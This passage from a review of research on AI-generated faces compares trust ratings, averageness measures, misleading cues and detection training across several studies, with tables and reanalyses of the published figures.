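An image generator could raise trust in two ways. It might render any face flatteringly, or it might invent people whose features look more trustworthy than those of people in ordinary photographs. Studies of invented faces cannot separate these explanations, because there is no real person to photograph for comparison. Researchers can separate them by comparing a photograph and an AI portrait of the same person.

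Long, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures*, used the phone app Remini to make AI portraits of 12 people. The app learned each person's appearance from at least eight stock photographs, then generated new portraits instead of editing existing photographs. For each person, the researchers chose a portrait that roughly matched a professional photograph in composition and expression.

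In December 2023, 817 US adults each rated three of the 12 people. They were split into four groups. Each group saw either AI portraits or photographs, and read either that an AI tool had generated the image or that a company called Stunning Headshots had taken it, so about half the participants read a false caption. They rated how competent, trustworthy, honest, dependable and reliable each person seemed, on a scale from 1 to 9, and the researchers averaged the five ratings.

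The AI portraits scored 0.12 points higher than the photographs, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, is roughly −0.11 to 0.34. Nightingale and Farid's gap would be about 0.45 points on a nine-point scale, which is outside that interval. Long and colleagues calculate that their experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a gap of 0.4 points. The experiment could have missed a small advantage, but probably not one as large as the earlier experiments found.

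The average includes participants who read that the picture came from an AI tool. The other caption credits a photographer, which is closer to a real case of someone concealing the use of AI. The published figures imply that the AI portraits scored about 0.1 points lower than the photographs under this caption. The difference between captions narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), so the lower score means little, but these participants showed no sign of trusting the AI portraits more.

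Better picture quality did not increase trust either. Participants rated the AI portraits 0.21 points higher on a seven-point quality scale, yet did not think significantly better of the people in them. The hiring experiment by Alvero and colleagues supports this, because candidates with retouched photographs were not rated significantly more trustworthy than the same candidates with unaltered ones.

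Together these results suggest that the advantage comes mainly from the kind of people the generators depict. Generators seem to favour attractive people. Alvero and colleagues gave text-to-image systems prompts that never mentioned beauty, yet human raters found the faces from all 23 systems in the comparison more attractive than photographs of real people, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale. Nightingale and Farid propose that generated faces are also closer to the average face.

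Long and colleagues' results could have other explanations, however. They looked for portraits that resembled the photographs, so they may have discarded those in which the app had flattered the face most. They also compared AI images with professional portraits, whereas Nightingale and Farid's real faces came from Flickr. If awkward lighting or a bad angle makes people in amateur pictures look less trustworthy, professional photography alone could remove the AI advantage. A cleaner test would compare casual photographs, professional photographs and AI portraits of the same people, including the portraits that the app had altered most.

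### Decisions about a particular person

A trustworthiness rating doesn't specify what the person in the picture would be trusted with. Robbins and Grigoryeva (2024) asked more specific questions in *The effects of facial appearance on measures of generalized trust*, to find out whether a survey scale for measuring trust in strangers gives similar results with different faces. In September 2022, 5,001 US adults imagined meeting each of six strangers and said how far they would trust each one to keep a damaging secret, repay a $1,000 loan, look after a child or loved one, and give advice about money. They answered on a four-point scale from no trust at all to complete trust.

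One group saw AI-generated faces from This Person Does Not Exist. Four other groups saw photographs from the Chicago Face Database, a research collection. Depending on the group, earlier raters had found these faces neutral, especially trustworthy, especially untrustworthy, or easy to classify by race. People trusted the AI-generated faces about as much as the real ones, except for the untrustworthy-looking real faces, which had a lower average than every other set.

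The most trustworthy-looking real faces did no better than the neutral ones either, so this result does not necessarily contradict the earlier experiments. A pleasant face may matter little when people are deciding whether to leave a child with someone. The scale also had only four steps, and the AI set contained only six faces, so the study could easily have missed a small advantage.

Robbins and Grigoryeva also compared the answers with participants' reports of their own behaviour, such as lending money to friends and leaving the door unlocked. People who trusted the strangers more reported more of this behaviour. The standardised coefficient was 0.38 for the original faces and did not differ significantly for the AI ones. This is a difference between people, so it does not show that a given person would lend more money to a stranger with a more trustworthy face.

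The hiring experiment by Alvero and colleagues comes closer to measuring a decision. Participants rated four candidates and then 20 more, all described as applicants for the same customer service job. Eight of the 20 had unaltered, retouched or AI-generated faces, depending on the participant's group, but their written qualifications were the same in every group. The researchers deliberately chose very attractive AI faces, which earlier raters had given an average of 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness, compared with 2.99 for the real faces.

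Even so, the AI-generated candidates gained little. Participants rated them 0.13 points more trustworthy and 0.16 points more hireable than the real candidates, on seven-point scales. They would have interviewed 84.8% of the AI-generated candidates and 82.5% of the real ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.27). The written qualifications probably reduced the influence of the face. Participants also wanted to interview most candidates in every group, so the interview rate had little room to rise.

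These AI faces were fairly easy to recognise: in a separate test, other people correctly called them AI-generated in 79% of their judgments. The hiring participants never had to classify the faces, so it is unclear how many noticed that they were AI-generated. Any suspicion was evidently too weak to cancel the small benefit.

The table compares the gaps in trust ratings from these experiments. The last column shows each gap divided by the difference between the highest and lowest possible ratings.

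| Experiment | AI images | Real images | Rating scale | AI minus real | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid | StyleGAN2 | Flickr photographs | 1–7 | 0.34 | 5.7% |
| McGuire and colleagues | StyleGAN2 | Flickr photographs | 1–7 | 0.33 | 5.5% |
| McGuire and colleagues | Adobe Firefly | Flickr photographs | 1–7 | 0.67 | 11.2% |
| Long and colleagues | Remini portraits of real people | Professional photographs of the same people | 1–9 | 0.12 (not significant) | 1.5% |
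| Alvero and colleagues | Very attractive faces, with written profiles | Unaltered photographs, with the same profiles | 1–7 | 0.13 | 2.2% |

The largest gaps come from experiments that showed faces on their own and mixed AI images with amateur photographs. The mixing itself may affect how people judge the faces. In the hiring experiment, 12 of the candidates were real people whose profiles were the same for every participant. Participants who also saw AI-generated candidates rated these 12 people 0.17 points less trustworthy and 0.15 points less hireable than participants who saw only real faces. They would have interviewed 72.5% of the 12, compared with 77.4% for participants who saw only real faces. Including retouched candidates had no such effect.

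The AI faces thus reduced trust in real candidates by slightly more than they gained themselves. The experiment does not show why, because the AI faces differed from the real ones in attractiveness, polish and demographic mix. The effect did not measurably grow as participants saw more AI faces. But if AI faces make the real faces beside them look worse, an experiment that mixes the two will exaggerate the advantage of an AI face seen on its own. Such a contrast would also fit the lower ratings real and GAN faces received once McGuire and colleagues added diffusion faces to the set.

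### Following a stranger's advice

Tucciarelli and colleagues tested whether people act on information from an AI-generated face. About 55 participants from their detection experiment returned three months later for this test. On each trial they saw one of the same 100 faces for three seconds, then a dense cloud of letters and a number that supposedly came from the person pictured. They then estimated how many letters there were. The true number was always 200, but the layout changed so that it seemed to vary. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy on a randomly chosen trial. The researchers measured conformity by how close each estimate was to the suggested number.

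In the planned comparison, participants followed suggestions from AI and real faces about equally (p = 0.84). The researchers then ran an unplanned analysis based on whether each participant had judged each face to be real three months earlier. When participants had judged a face real, their answers were about 8% closer to the suggestion, and their odds of copying the number exactly were a third higher. Whether the face actually was real made no significant difference.

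Participants had good reason to behave this way, because the researchers had told them that the real people tried hard to give a correct estimate, whereas an algorithm produced the numbers for AI faces at random. Anyone who accepted this should have preferred advice from faces that seemed real. The result shows that beliefs about whether a face is real can influence a decision when the difference matters, but not that a realistic face wins trust by itself.

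In a further experiment, the researchers told 116 participants before the estimating task that some faces were artificial and that people use such faces for purposes including fake social media profiles. Another 116 learned this only after the task. The group told beforehand followed the suggestions modestly less closely. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one told beforehand would have followed the suggestions less closely about 59% of the time.

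The loss of trust probably affected real faces as well as artificial ones. The researchers measured it across both kinds, and even informed participants could barely tell them apart (d′ = 0.15). The warning also mentioned malicious uses, so some participants may have reacted more to the idea of deception than to the presence of AI images.

Participants who knew about the fakes also copied the exact number more often from faces they later judged to be real. Uninformed participants showed no such preference. The truth default would predict this, because they had no reason to ask which faces were real.

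This experiment also offers direct evidence on whether trust ratings predict behaviour. Uninformed participants were more likely to copy the exact number from faces that separate raters had scored as more trustworthy, with an odds ratio of 1.15. Among informed participants the ratio was 0.96, which is practically no effect. A trustworthy appearance may therefore influence decisions until people learn that some of the faces are fake. The evidence is weak because the effect appeared only in exact copying and was one of many that the researchers tested, with a p-value of 0.026.

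### Trust with something at stake

Copying a stranger's estimate is very different from sending the stranger money. Nobody in these experiments could lose savings, a password or a job by trusting an invented person. Most participants were paid online volunteers who had agreed to judge pictures, and a generous rating had no consequences for them. Because the face was all they had to judge, they may have given more weight to small differences between faces than they would when deciding whether to reply to a message.

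Economists use a game to measure trust when money is at stake. One player receives some money and may send part of it to a partner. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to return. Sending more shows greater trust, because the partner may keep everything. To test AI-generated faces, a researcher could vary only the partner's picture and compare the amounts sent. If players sent more to partners with AI-generated faces, the gap in ratings would also appear in behaviour. Otherwise, the ratings would be better treated as evidence about first impressions alone.

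Even a game would leave out most of what happens in a long fraud. A victim sees a name, a work history and perhaps other pictures, and may exchange messages for weeks before being asked for money. By then the conversation probably matters far more than a third of a point on a first impression. The face is more likely to matter at the start, when the target decides whether to answer. Someone who contacts 100,000 people and raises the reply rate from 1% to 1.1% gains 100 conversations, so an effect too small to notice in any one person could still be useful at that scale.

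Average ratings can also mislead, because a fraudster can choose a face that looks more trustworthy than average. Ivory and Nightingale found that source, gender, race and closeness to the average face together explained only about 41% of the variation in trust ratings of McGuire and colleagues' 1,200 faces. Much therefore depends on the particular face, and anyone with a generator can keep producing faces until a suitable one appears. But a fraudster who steals photographs can be selective too, so the relevant comparison is between a well-chosen AI face and a well-chosen real one. A field experiment could make that comparison by sending identical contact requests from accounts that differ only in the picture and counting how many people accept.

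## Which features make AI-generated faces look real and trustworthy

Researchers often suggest that AI-generated faces look real and trustworthy because they are unusually average. This idea comes from a theory of how people recognise faces. For some years it rested more on argument than on measurement, but researchers have since tested several parts of it, with mixed results.

### Face-space and the averageness hypothesis

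In 1991 the psychologist Tim Valentine proposed that people represent faces as points in a space with many dimensions, now called face-space. Each dimension is a way in which faces differ. The average face lies at the centre, and the more a face differs from it, the further out it lies. Nobody knows exactly what the dimensions are, so researchers infer a face's position, for example by asking people how much it would stand out in a crowd.

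The theory assumes that common features cluster around the centre and rare ones are scattered further out. A face near the centre therefore has many close neighbours. It seems familiar, and often attractive, but people confuse it with other faces and find it harder to remember than a distinctive face, which has few neighbours.

Miller and colleagues argue that a generator picks up the most common features of its training photographs and exaggerates them, so its faces are even closer to the average face than real ones are. StyleGAN2's truncation trick adds to the effect by moving each face's settings towards the average. Viewers would then find the faces familiar and take that familiarity as a sign that the person exists.

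The link to trust comes from research on ordinary faces. Sofer and colleagues argued in *What Is Typical Is Good* (2015) that a typical face looks more trustworthy. In a passage quoted in *A Face to Love or Trust*, they suggest that this happens through familiarity, since people like familiar faces more and judge them to be safer. *From likely to likable* (2020) puts the relationship in mathematical form. Ratings of trustworthiness and attractiveness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of a face's likelihood, a measure of how common its combination of features is. In the simplest face-space, where the dimensions are independent and equally spread,

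log-likelihood = constant − d²/2

where d is the distance from the average face in standard deviations. Trust would then fall with the square of that distance.

Li and Liu (2021), in *The Nonlinear and Gender-Related Relationships of Face Attractiveness and Typicality*, found that trust generally peaked around the average face, but that the most trustworthy faces were not always typical. Typicality mattered more for neutral and untrustworthy faces, and attractiveness more for trustworthy ones. An average face may therefore avoid distrust without being the most trusted. What counts as average also depends on the viewer. *For Your Local Eyes Only* (2017) found, in experiments in Japan and Israel, that people trusted faces typical of their own culture more than faces typical of the other.

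### The impressions that mislead viewers

Miller and colleagues tested the hypothesis by asking 610 more people to rate the 200 White faces from their detection experiment. Each person rated either the men or the women on one of 14 attributes, so 20 to 27 people rated each face on each attribute. The raters did not know that any faces were AI-generated, and the researchers excluded 44 who guessed this. Four attributes came from face-space theory: distinctiveness, memorability, familiarity and attractiveness. Nine came from cues that participants in the detection experiment said they had used, and the last was age.

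The researchers first tested which of 14 attributes predicted how many viewers had judged a face to be human. Together the attributes accounted for 62% of the variation between faces. Viewers were more likely to judge a face human if raters found it well proportioned (a standardised coefficient of 0.67), alive in the eyes (0.37) or familiar (0.20). They were less likely to do so if raters found it smooth-skinned (−0.61), attractive (−0.27), symmetrical (−0.21) or memorable (−0.17). Each coefficient describes the effect of one attribute with the other 13 held constant.

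An attribute can sway viewers without differing between AI and real faces, and it can differ without swaying anyone. Miller and colleagues separated the two using a lens model, a method based on the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. For each attribute,

indirect effect = (difference between real and AI faces) × (weight viewers gave the attribute)

The table lists the six attributes with statistically significant effects. A negative result means the attribute made AI faces seem more human than real ones, and a positive result means it helped viewers tell them apart.

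| Attribute | AI faces, compared with real ones | Viewers took this as a sign of | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion | better proportioned | a human | −0.47 |
| Familiarity | more familiar | a human | −0.11 |
| Memorability | less memorable | a human | −0.10 |
| Attractiveness | more attractive | AI | 0.15 |
| Symmetry | more symmetrical | AI | 0.15 |
| Lighting | more consistent | AI | 0.07 |

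The three misleading attributes add up to −0.67 and the three helpful ones to 0.37. Viewers were right to suspect that attractive, symmetrical faces were AI-generated, but good proportions lowered their suspicion more than any other attribute raised it.

Averageness itself is not in the table. Raters found the AI faces less distinctive than the real ones, as the hypothesis predicts, but viewers gave distinctiveness almost no weight. If averageness made the faces look real, it did so through the impressions that accompany it, such as familiarity. (The paper's list of questions prints the wording for distinctiveness beside lighting and the wording for lighting beside distinctiveness. This is probably a slip in the list alone, but if it also affected the data, the two results would change places.)

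The 14 attributes explain about half of the hyperrealism effect, although Miller and colleagues conclude that they explain most of it. The total effect of a face being real or AI-generated was −0.41, and −0.22 remained after the model allowed for all the attributes. That remainder came from something the raters did not capture. The 62% figure refers to variation from one face to another, not to this effect.

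The individual coefficients are also hard to interpret because the attributes overlap. A well-proportioned face is usually fairly symmetrical, yet the coefficients for proportion and symmetry have opposite signs. The researchers did not alter any faces, so the results show which impressions go together with a judgment of "human", but not whether improving a face's proportions would make it more convincing. An experiment that changed one attribute at a time could settle this.

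The ratings were nevertheless enough to identify nearly all the AI faces. Miller and colleagues trained a random forest on them, a program that combines the votes of many simple decision trees, and tested it on faces left out of its training. It correctly classified 93 of the 100 AI faces and 95 of the 100 real ones, or 94% overall. Participants in the detection task had scored 43% on the same pictures.

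This comparison favors the program because it was trained on correctly labeled faces, whereas the participants got no feedback. The program also used ratings averaged across more than 20 people per attribute, which are far more reliable than a single viewer's impressions. All the AI faces came from StyleGAN2, so the same rules may not work on faces from another generator. Still, the result shows that people noticed the relevant differences but drew the wrong conclusions from them.

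### Familiarity in a memory test

*Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) tested people's memory for faces instead of asking for their opinions on how familiar or memorable the faces were. The study used 32 photographs of White people and 32 AI faces from the website Generated Photos, all in greyscale and cropped to remove the hair and outline. The 54 participants rated the attractiveness of half the faces without knowing that a memory test would follow. They then saw pairs of faces and picked the one in each pair that they had seen before.

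The results for different pairs suggest that AI faces are less memorable than real ones, although participants recognised 72.9% of the AI faces and only 66.6% of the real ones.

| Face seen before | New face beside it | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 74.8% |
| AI | AI | 65.5% |
| AI | Real | 79.8% |
| Real | AI | 58.2% |

When both faces in a pair were AI-generated, participants did worse than when both were real. AI faces had an advantage only in mixed pairs, where participants chose the AI face about 61% of the time although it was correct only half the time. Sulimani and colleagues suggest that AI faces resemble one another, so people easily mistake a new one for one they saw earlier. Face-space theory predicts this for faces crowded near the centre. If so, the apparent gain in memory is mostly a false sense of familiarity, which also misled Miller and colleagues' viewers.

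### Super-recognisers and averageness

Averageness can also reveal that a face is AI-generated. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn and colleagues measured it with neural networks optimised to identify people. These networks convert each face into a list of numbers that gives its position in a face-space. The AI faces lay closer to the centre of this space than the real ones, and so were more average. Super-recognisers were more likely to judge a face AI-generated if it lay closer to the centre, but the motivated controls showed no such pattern.

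According to Dolan, the controls relied heavily on apparent age instead. They often assumed that older-looking faces were real, which caused errors. The super-recognisers' better cue gave them only a modest advantage, because many real people also have fairly average faces. Four of the paper's six authors had also worked on the hyperrealism experiments, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

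Dunn told Dolan that traditional theories might lead one to expect the most human-looking faces at the centre, and that his team found the opposite. There is a geometric reason to be suspicious of a central face. If face-space had 50 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, a typical face would lie about √50, or 7, units from the centre, because almost everyone is unusual in some respects. Fewer than one face in a million would lie within half that distance. Faces are packed most densely at the centre, but that region is so small that it contains hardly any of them, so a face that is average in every respect is very rare. The same argument holds for any large number of dimensions.

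### Measuring averageness from facial landmarks

Ivory and Nightingale made the most direct test of the hypothesis. They took the 1,200 real, StyleGAN2 and Firefly faces from McGuire and colleagues' experiments and used software to locate 478 points on each face, around features such as the eyes and mouth. They moved, scaled and rotated the sets of points until they lined up, a procedure called Procrustes analysis. Next they averaged the real faces within each of eight groups, defined by gender and race, to produce eight prototypes. The score for each face was

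averageness = −√(sum of squared distances between its points and those of its prototype)

The minus sign makes higher scores mean more average faces.

StyleGAN2 and Firefly faces were both more average than the real ones, by roughly half a standard deviation, and did not differ significantly from each other. The first part of the hypothesis therefore holds for these two generators. The true gap between real and StyleGAN2 faces may be larger, because Nightingale and Farid had chosen real photographs that resembled the AI faces.

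The evidence was weaker for the second part, that averageness makes AI faces look real. If it did, viewers should have made more mistakes on the more average AI faces. Ivory and Nightingale compared each face's averageness with the share of viewers who classified it correctly, separately for the 24 combinations of source, gender and race. None of the trends was statistically significant.

In all eight tests of StyleGAN2 faces, however, accuracy fell as averageness rose, as predicted, by an average of 3 percentage points per standard deviation. Separate tests on 50 faces each could easily miss an effect of that size, and one combined test might have found it. But even if the effect is real, half a standard deviation of extra averageness would account for only 1 or 2 percentage points, whereas viewers in Miller and colleagues' study judged AI faces human 15 points more often than real ones.

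Averageness was more clearly related to trust, but only for some groups. The next table shows how many points trust ratings changed on a seven-point scale for each standard deviation increase in averageness. Asterisks mark statistically significant trends.

| Faces shown | Real | StyleGAN2 | Firefly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.23* | 0.22 | 0.25* |
| Black men | 0.38* | 0.40* | 0.43* |
| East Asian women | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.09 |
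| East Asian men | −0.21* | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| South Asian women | 0.13 | 0.37* | 0.29* |
| South Asian men | −0.14 | 0.48* | −0.01 |
| White women | 0.18 | 0.66* | 0.20 |
| White men | −0.04 | 0.24* | 0.17 |

Ten trends were significantly positive and one was significantly negative. Chance would produce about one significant result in 24 tests, so averageness evidently matters for some faces. The trend for Black faces was similar whatever the source, while East Asian faces showed no benefit from being more average. Ivory and Nightingale have no firm explanation for these differences.

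By a rough calculation, averageness could explain a little under half of the trust advantage that StyleGAN2 faces have over real ones, and about a tenth of Firefly's. The eight StyleGAN2 trends average 0.29 points per standard deviation of averageness, so half a standard deviation more would add about 0.15 points. The same calculation for Firefly gives less than 0.1 points. Firefly faces were no more average than StyleGAN2 faces but had twice the trust advantage, so something else must account for most of Firefly's advantage.

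Ivory and Nightingale suggest that truncation may explain why averageness and trust were more closely linked in StyleGAN2 faces. Truncation limits the faces to a range that viewers treat as trustworthy, whereas diffusion models do not use it and draw on more natural variation. They acknowledge that this explanation is speculative. Firefly faces were about as average without truncation, so it cannot be the only way to produce an average face.

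### What "average" means in each study

The studies measured averageness in three ways. Miller and colleagues asked people how distinctive each face looked, Dunn and colleagues used neural networks, and Ivory and Nightingale used the positions of facial landmarks. These measures may disagree because landmarks capture the shape of a face but not its skin, colouring, hair or ears, any of which could make someone look distinctive. A broad smile also moves the landmarks, so their positions reflect expression as well as face shape.

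The 400 Firefly faces in Ivory and Nightingale's analysis were more average than real faces when measured by their landmarks. But participants in a study by Ivory and colleagues rated 20 faces from the same collection as slightly more likely to stand out than real faces, with average ratings of 3.18 and 3.05 on a five-point scale. Those 20 faces may have been unusual, or participants may have noticed something other than shape. The 20 faces also showed no hyperrealism.

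Ivory and Nightingale contrast their result with the super-recognisers' use of averageness. They propose that geometric and perceived averageness may be different, or that super-recognisers may mistake another cue for averageness. The contrast is smaller for ordinary viewers. Dunn and colleagues' controls did not use averageness, Miller and colleagues' viewers gave distinctiveness almost no weight, and Ivory and Nightingale found no significant link between averageness and accuracy. Only super-recognisers seem to use the cue, and nobody has yet compared super-recognisers' answers with landmark measurements.

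### Skin and attractiveness

Smooth skin strongly affects whether a face looks real, but its value as a cue seems to depend on the generator. Participants in Miller and colleagues' study were much less likely to judge smooth-skinned faces human, but this hardly improved their accuracy, which implies that the StyleGAN2 faces were not much smoother than the real ones. The cue did help with Firefly faces. Ivory and colleagues asked participants how much they had used each of eight attributes, and skin smoothness was the only one whose use was associated with higher accuracy. In Sulimani and colleagues' experiment, 67% of participants mentioned skin or other surface details, and the group classified about 65% of faces correctly.

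Attractiveness is a less consistent cue. It helped Miller and colleagues' viewers, and Tucciarelli and colleagues also found that viewers doubted attractive faces. Sulimani and colleagues' participants rated the AI faces a full point more attractive on a seven-point scale, but attractiveness did not predict which faces they classified correctly. In Dolan's (2025) *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI-generated*, participants saw only photographs of real people but confidently called many of them fake, and their impressions of attractiveness and trustworthiness strongly influenced their answers.

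People found Firefly faces less realistic than StyleGAN2 faces but trusted them more, a result that Lancaster University calls puzzling. Attractiveness could help explain this, but the evidence that it raises trust in AI faces is weak, since even very attractive AI faces had little advantage in the hiring experiment by Alvero and colleagues. To test the explanation, researchers would need to compare Firefly faces with equally attractive real ones.

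### Smiles, picture quality and selection

Smiling cannot explain why people trusted StyleGAN2 faces more than real ones, because the StyleGAN2 faces smiled less often. It did not explain hyperrealism either, since neither expressiveness nor apparent happiness had a significant indirect effect in the lens model. But the smile counts do not cover Firefly, and Ivory and Nightingale's model of trust did not include happiness. Smiling could still be a reason for Firefly's larger trust advantage, because a generator trained largely on stock photographs may well produce more smiles than people show in their own pictures.

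The AI and real faces in Miller and colleagues' study differed in rated picture quality, but viewers did not use this difference to tell them apart. In Long and colleagues' comparison of photographs and AI portraits, better picture quality did not significantly raise trust.

Experimenters may also make their sample of AI faces more average when they choose which images to use. If they discard images with strange teeth or misshapen ears, they will probably also discard some that are merely unusual, and the remaining faces will be closer to the average than the generator's full output. Kamali and colleagues showed that selection makes AI images more convincing, but they did not measure averageness or trust. Measuring the facial landmarks of a generator's output before and after screening would show how much of the averageness comes from the generator and how much from the screening.

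### Training photographs that mostly show White people

The University of Aberdeen's *AI faces look more real than actual human faces* attributes the finding that only White StyleGAN2 faces showed hyperrealism to the White majority in the training photographs. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Miller and colleagues collected ratings only for White faces, so they could not show whether other StyleGAN2 faces were less average or less well proportioned. The trust results fit the explanation only partly, because averageness raised trust in South Asian StyleGAN2 faces as well as White ones, even though South Asian faces were a minority in the training photographs. Newer systems are harder to examine because their makers often do not disclose the training pictures. Kramer and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company knows what DALL·E was trained on,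 and their DALL·E faces looked more real than photographs even in an ethnically balanced set.

Miller and colleagues propose comparing a generator trained on equal numbers of faces from each group with separate generators each trained on one group. If the White majority in the training photographs causes the difference, the balanced generator should produce faces that look equally real in every group. Neither they nor Ivory and Nightingale made this comparison in their experiments.

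## Whether training improves detection

If viewers notice the relevant differences between AI-generated and real faces but draw the wrong conclusions from them, training might teach them to draw better ones. The earliest training instead taught people to look for rendering flaws, such as a malformed ear or mismatched earrings.

In the second experiment of their 2022 paper, Nightingale and Farid showed 219 new participants the flaws that StyleGAN2 tends to produce, then told them after every face whether they had been right. These participants scored 59%, compared with 48% in the first experiment, but still misjudged about four faces in ten. For a viewer with no bias, 59% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.46, up from −0.09 in the first experiment. Everyone received both the lesson on flaws and the feedback, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

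In 2023 Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg compared three kinds of help. One group saw labelled examples of StyleGAN2 faces, another began by reading advice about flaws, and a third read the advice and then received reminders. None did significantly better than a control group. Later papers disagree about the size of the difference. Gray and colleagues report accuracy of about 60% for the trained groups and 51% for the control group, while *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) calls the gains negligible. A nine-point gap would be nearly as large as the one Nightingale and Farid found.

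### Five minutes on rendering flaws

Gray and colleagues tested a lesson of about five minutes on spotting flaws in AI-generated faces. Participants saw six flawed AI faces with captions that named the fault, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. They then judged ten faces, with feedback after each, and looked at the flawed examples again. The test used 80 StyleGAN3 faces and 80 photographs of real people, none of which had appeared in the lesson. No face had glasses, a hat or a hand in front of it.

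The single-face task compared 63 super-recognisers and 61 ordinary controls who had no training with 76 other super-recognisers and 70 other controls who had been trained. Untrained super-recognisers identified 41% of the AI faces and trained ones 64%. Among controls, the figures were 31% and 51%. Trained controls did at least ten percentage points better than untrained controls on more than half of the AI faces and worse on only nine, so a few obvious fakes cannot account for the improvement.

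The lesson helped super-recognisers and controls by a similar amount. Gray and colleagues infer that super-recognisers' initial advantage comes from something other than spotting rendering flaws, since people who already used those flaws should have had less to learn. The lesson also slowed both groups down. Controls typically spent 1.6 seconds on each face without the lesson and 3.0 seconds with it, and among trained controls the slower ones tended to be more accurate. Some of the benefit may therefore come from looking longer, which people scrolling through profile pictures seldom do.

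### Seeing better or answering "AI" more often

A viewer can catch more AI faces by distinguishing them better from real ones, or simply by calling more faces AI. The definitions of d′ and c separate the two:

z(hits) = d′/2 − c

z(false alarms) = −d′/2 − c

A higher d′ raises hits and lowers false alarms. A lower c raises both.

In Gray and colleagues' control groups, sensitivity (d′) rose from −0.49 to −0.07 with training, which adds 0.21 to z(hits). Response bias (c) fell from 0.34 to almost zero, which adds 0.35. About three-fifths of the improvement in z(hits) therefore came from a greater readiness to answer "AI". Trained controls no longer tended to mistake AI faces for the real ones, but their d′ did not differ significantly from chance. Among super-recognisers, d′ rose from 0.02 to 0.74 and c fell from 0.32 to −0.02, and the two changes contributed about equally.

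Results from the pair task, where such a bias has no effect, support this reading. Trained controls got 48% of pairs right, compared with 42% for untrained controls. Among super-recognisers, the scores were 64% with training and 54% without.

Training can raise the percentage of correct answers without a clear gain in sensitivity. In *AI Synthesised Faces*, McGuire, Nightingale and Taylor gave participants tutorials on visual flaws and tested them on GAN faces, diffusion faces and photographs. In their initial analysis, the trained group got 62% right and the control group 55%, a significant difference. But sensitivity (d′) was 0.34 in the trained group and 0.26 in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. The trained group was also more willing to answer "AI", with a c of −0.56 compared with 0.01 in the control group. That willingness can raise accuracy if AI faces outnumber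 real ones. If each of the three kinds made up a third of the set, the reported d′ and c imply scores of about 63% and 55%, very close to the actual ones. With equal numbers of AI and real faces, the trained group would have scored about 56%.

Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, had 184 people judge 16 faces, then gave some of them a lesson and the others a five-minute coffee break before they all judged 16 more. Trained participants then recognised many more of the AI faces than the control group, but they also mistook many more of the real ones for AI. Their overall accuracy was 71%, against 68% for the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

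These averages combine very different results for the two types of generator. Participants recognised more than 90% of the diffusion faces as AI-generated with or without the lesson, but only 24% of the GAN faces without it and 63% with it. Comparing the GAN faces alone with the real ones gives a d′ of about 0.07 for the control group and 0.67 for the trained group. Participants apparently learned something about the harder faces, although the estimate is based on only four of them.

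*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, whose lessons raised accuracy on GAN faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered it on real faces by 5.

Kamali and colleagues report the reverse from an experiment with 32 US intelligence analysts, who judged 40 images before and 40 after a half-hour talk by an expert. The AI images came from diffusion tools, and a quarter of all the images were portraits. Half the analysts saw one set of images first, and half saw the other first. Accuracy rose by 1 point in one half and by 10 points in the other. The average of the two changes, about 5.5 points, estimates the effect of the lesson. The researchers instead give the difference between them, 9 points, which arises because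 one set was harder. They make the same mistake in giving a gain of 14 points on real images. Correcting it reduces that gain to about 3 points and puts the gain on AI images at about 8. A reported gain of 40 points on portraits is also doubtful because it comes from the same calculation.

The signal detection analysis does average across the two orders. In it, sensitivity improved by 0.36, with only a small, non-significant shift towards answering "AI".

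The table compares untrained with trained performance. Figures marked "about" follow from the published averages by arithmetic.

| Study | AI faces called AI | Real faces called AI | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues, controls | 31% → 51% | about 46% → 51% | −0.49 → −0.07 | 0.34 → 0.00 |
| Gray and colleagues, super-recognisers | 41% → 64% | about 37% → 36% | 0.02 → 0.74 | 0.32 → −0.02 |
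| McGuire and colleagues | about 55% → 77% | about 44% → 65% | 0.26 → 0.34 | 0.01 → −0.56 |
| Rehman and colleagues | 58% → 79% | 22% → 37% | about 0.99 → 1.15 | about 0.29 → −0.24 |
| Kamali and colleagues (images of all kinds) | about 78% → 86% | about 36% → 33% | up 0.36 | down 0.12 |

Among ordinary profile pictures, where AI faces are rare, a lean towards "AI" would mainly produce false accusations.

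### Lessons about the whole face

Recent lessons focus less on flaws and more on the general impressions that Miller and colleagues found to mislead viewers. The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes a 15-to-20-minute lesson called DISCERN-AI. Participants first learn to reverse some of their instincts, treating a well-proportioned, familiar face as possibly fake and a memorable one as probably real. They then learn to notice cues people overlook, such as a very polished picture, and finally to ignore smooth skin and smiles.

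Seabrooke, Pattni and Highman, in *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*, tested the DISCERN-AI lesson on StyleGAN2 faces in four experiments with 661 participants. Participants performed below chance without the lesson and above chance after it. According to the University of Southampton, trained participants correctly identified more AI faces and mistook fewer real faces for AI, so they had not merely become more suspicious.

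Viewers may need to learn less than it seems to move from below chance to above it. A viewer with a d′ of −0.49 who reversed every answer would have a d′ of 0.49 and, with no bias, would get about 60% right.

In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026), 45 participants rated around 100 faces for distinctiveness, memorability, proportion, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. They knew which faces were AI-generated but had to work out for themselves how the six qualities differed between the two kinds. *People can learn to spot AI faces* (Dawel, Mah and colleagues) reports a test in which participants picked the one AI face out of three. Average accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, where guessing would give 33%. Every participant improved, and several came close to 100%.

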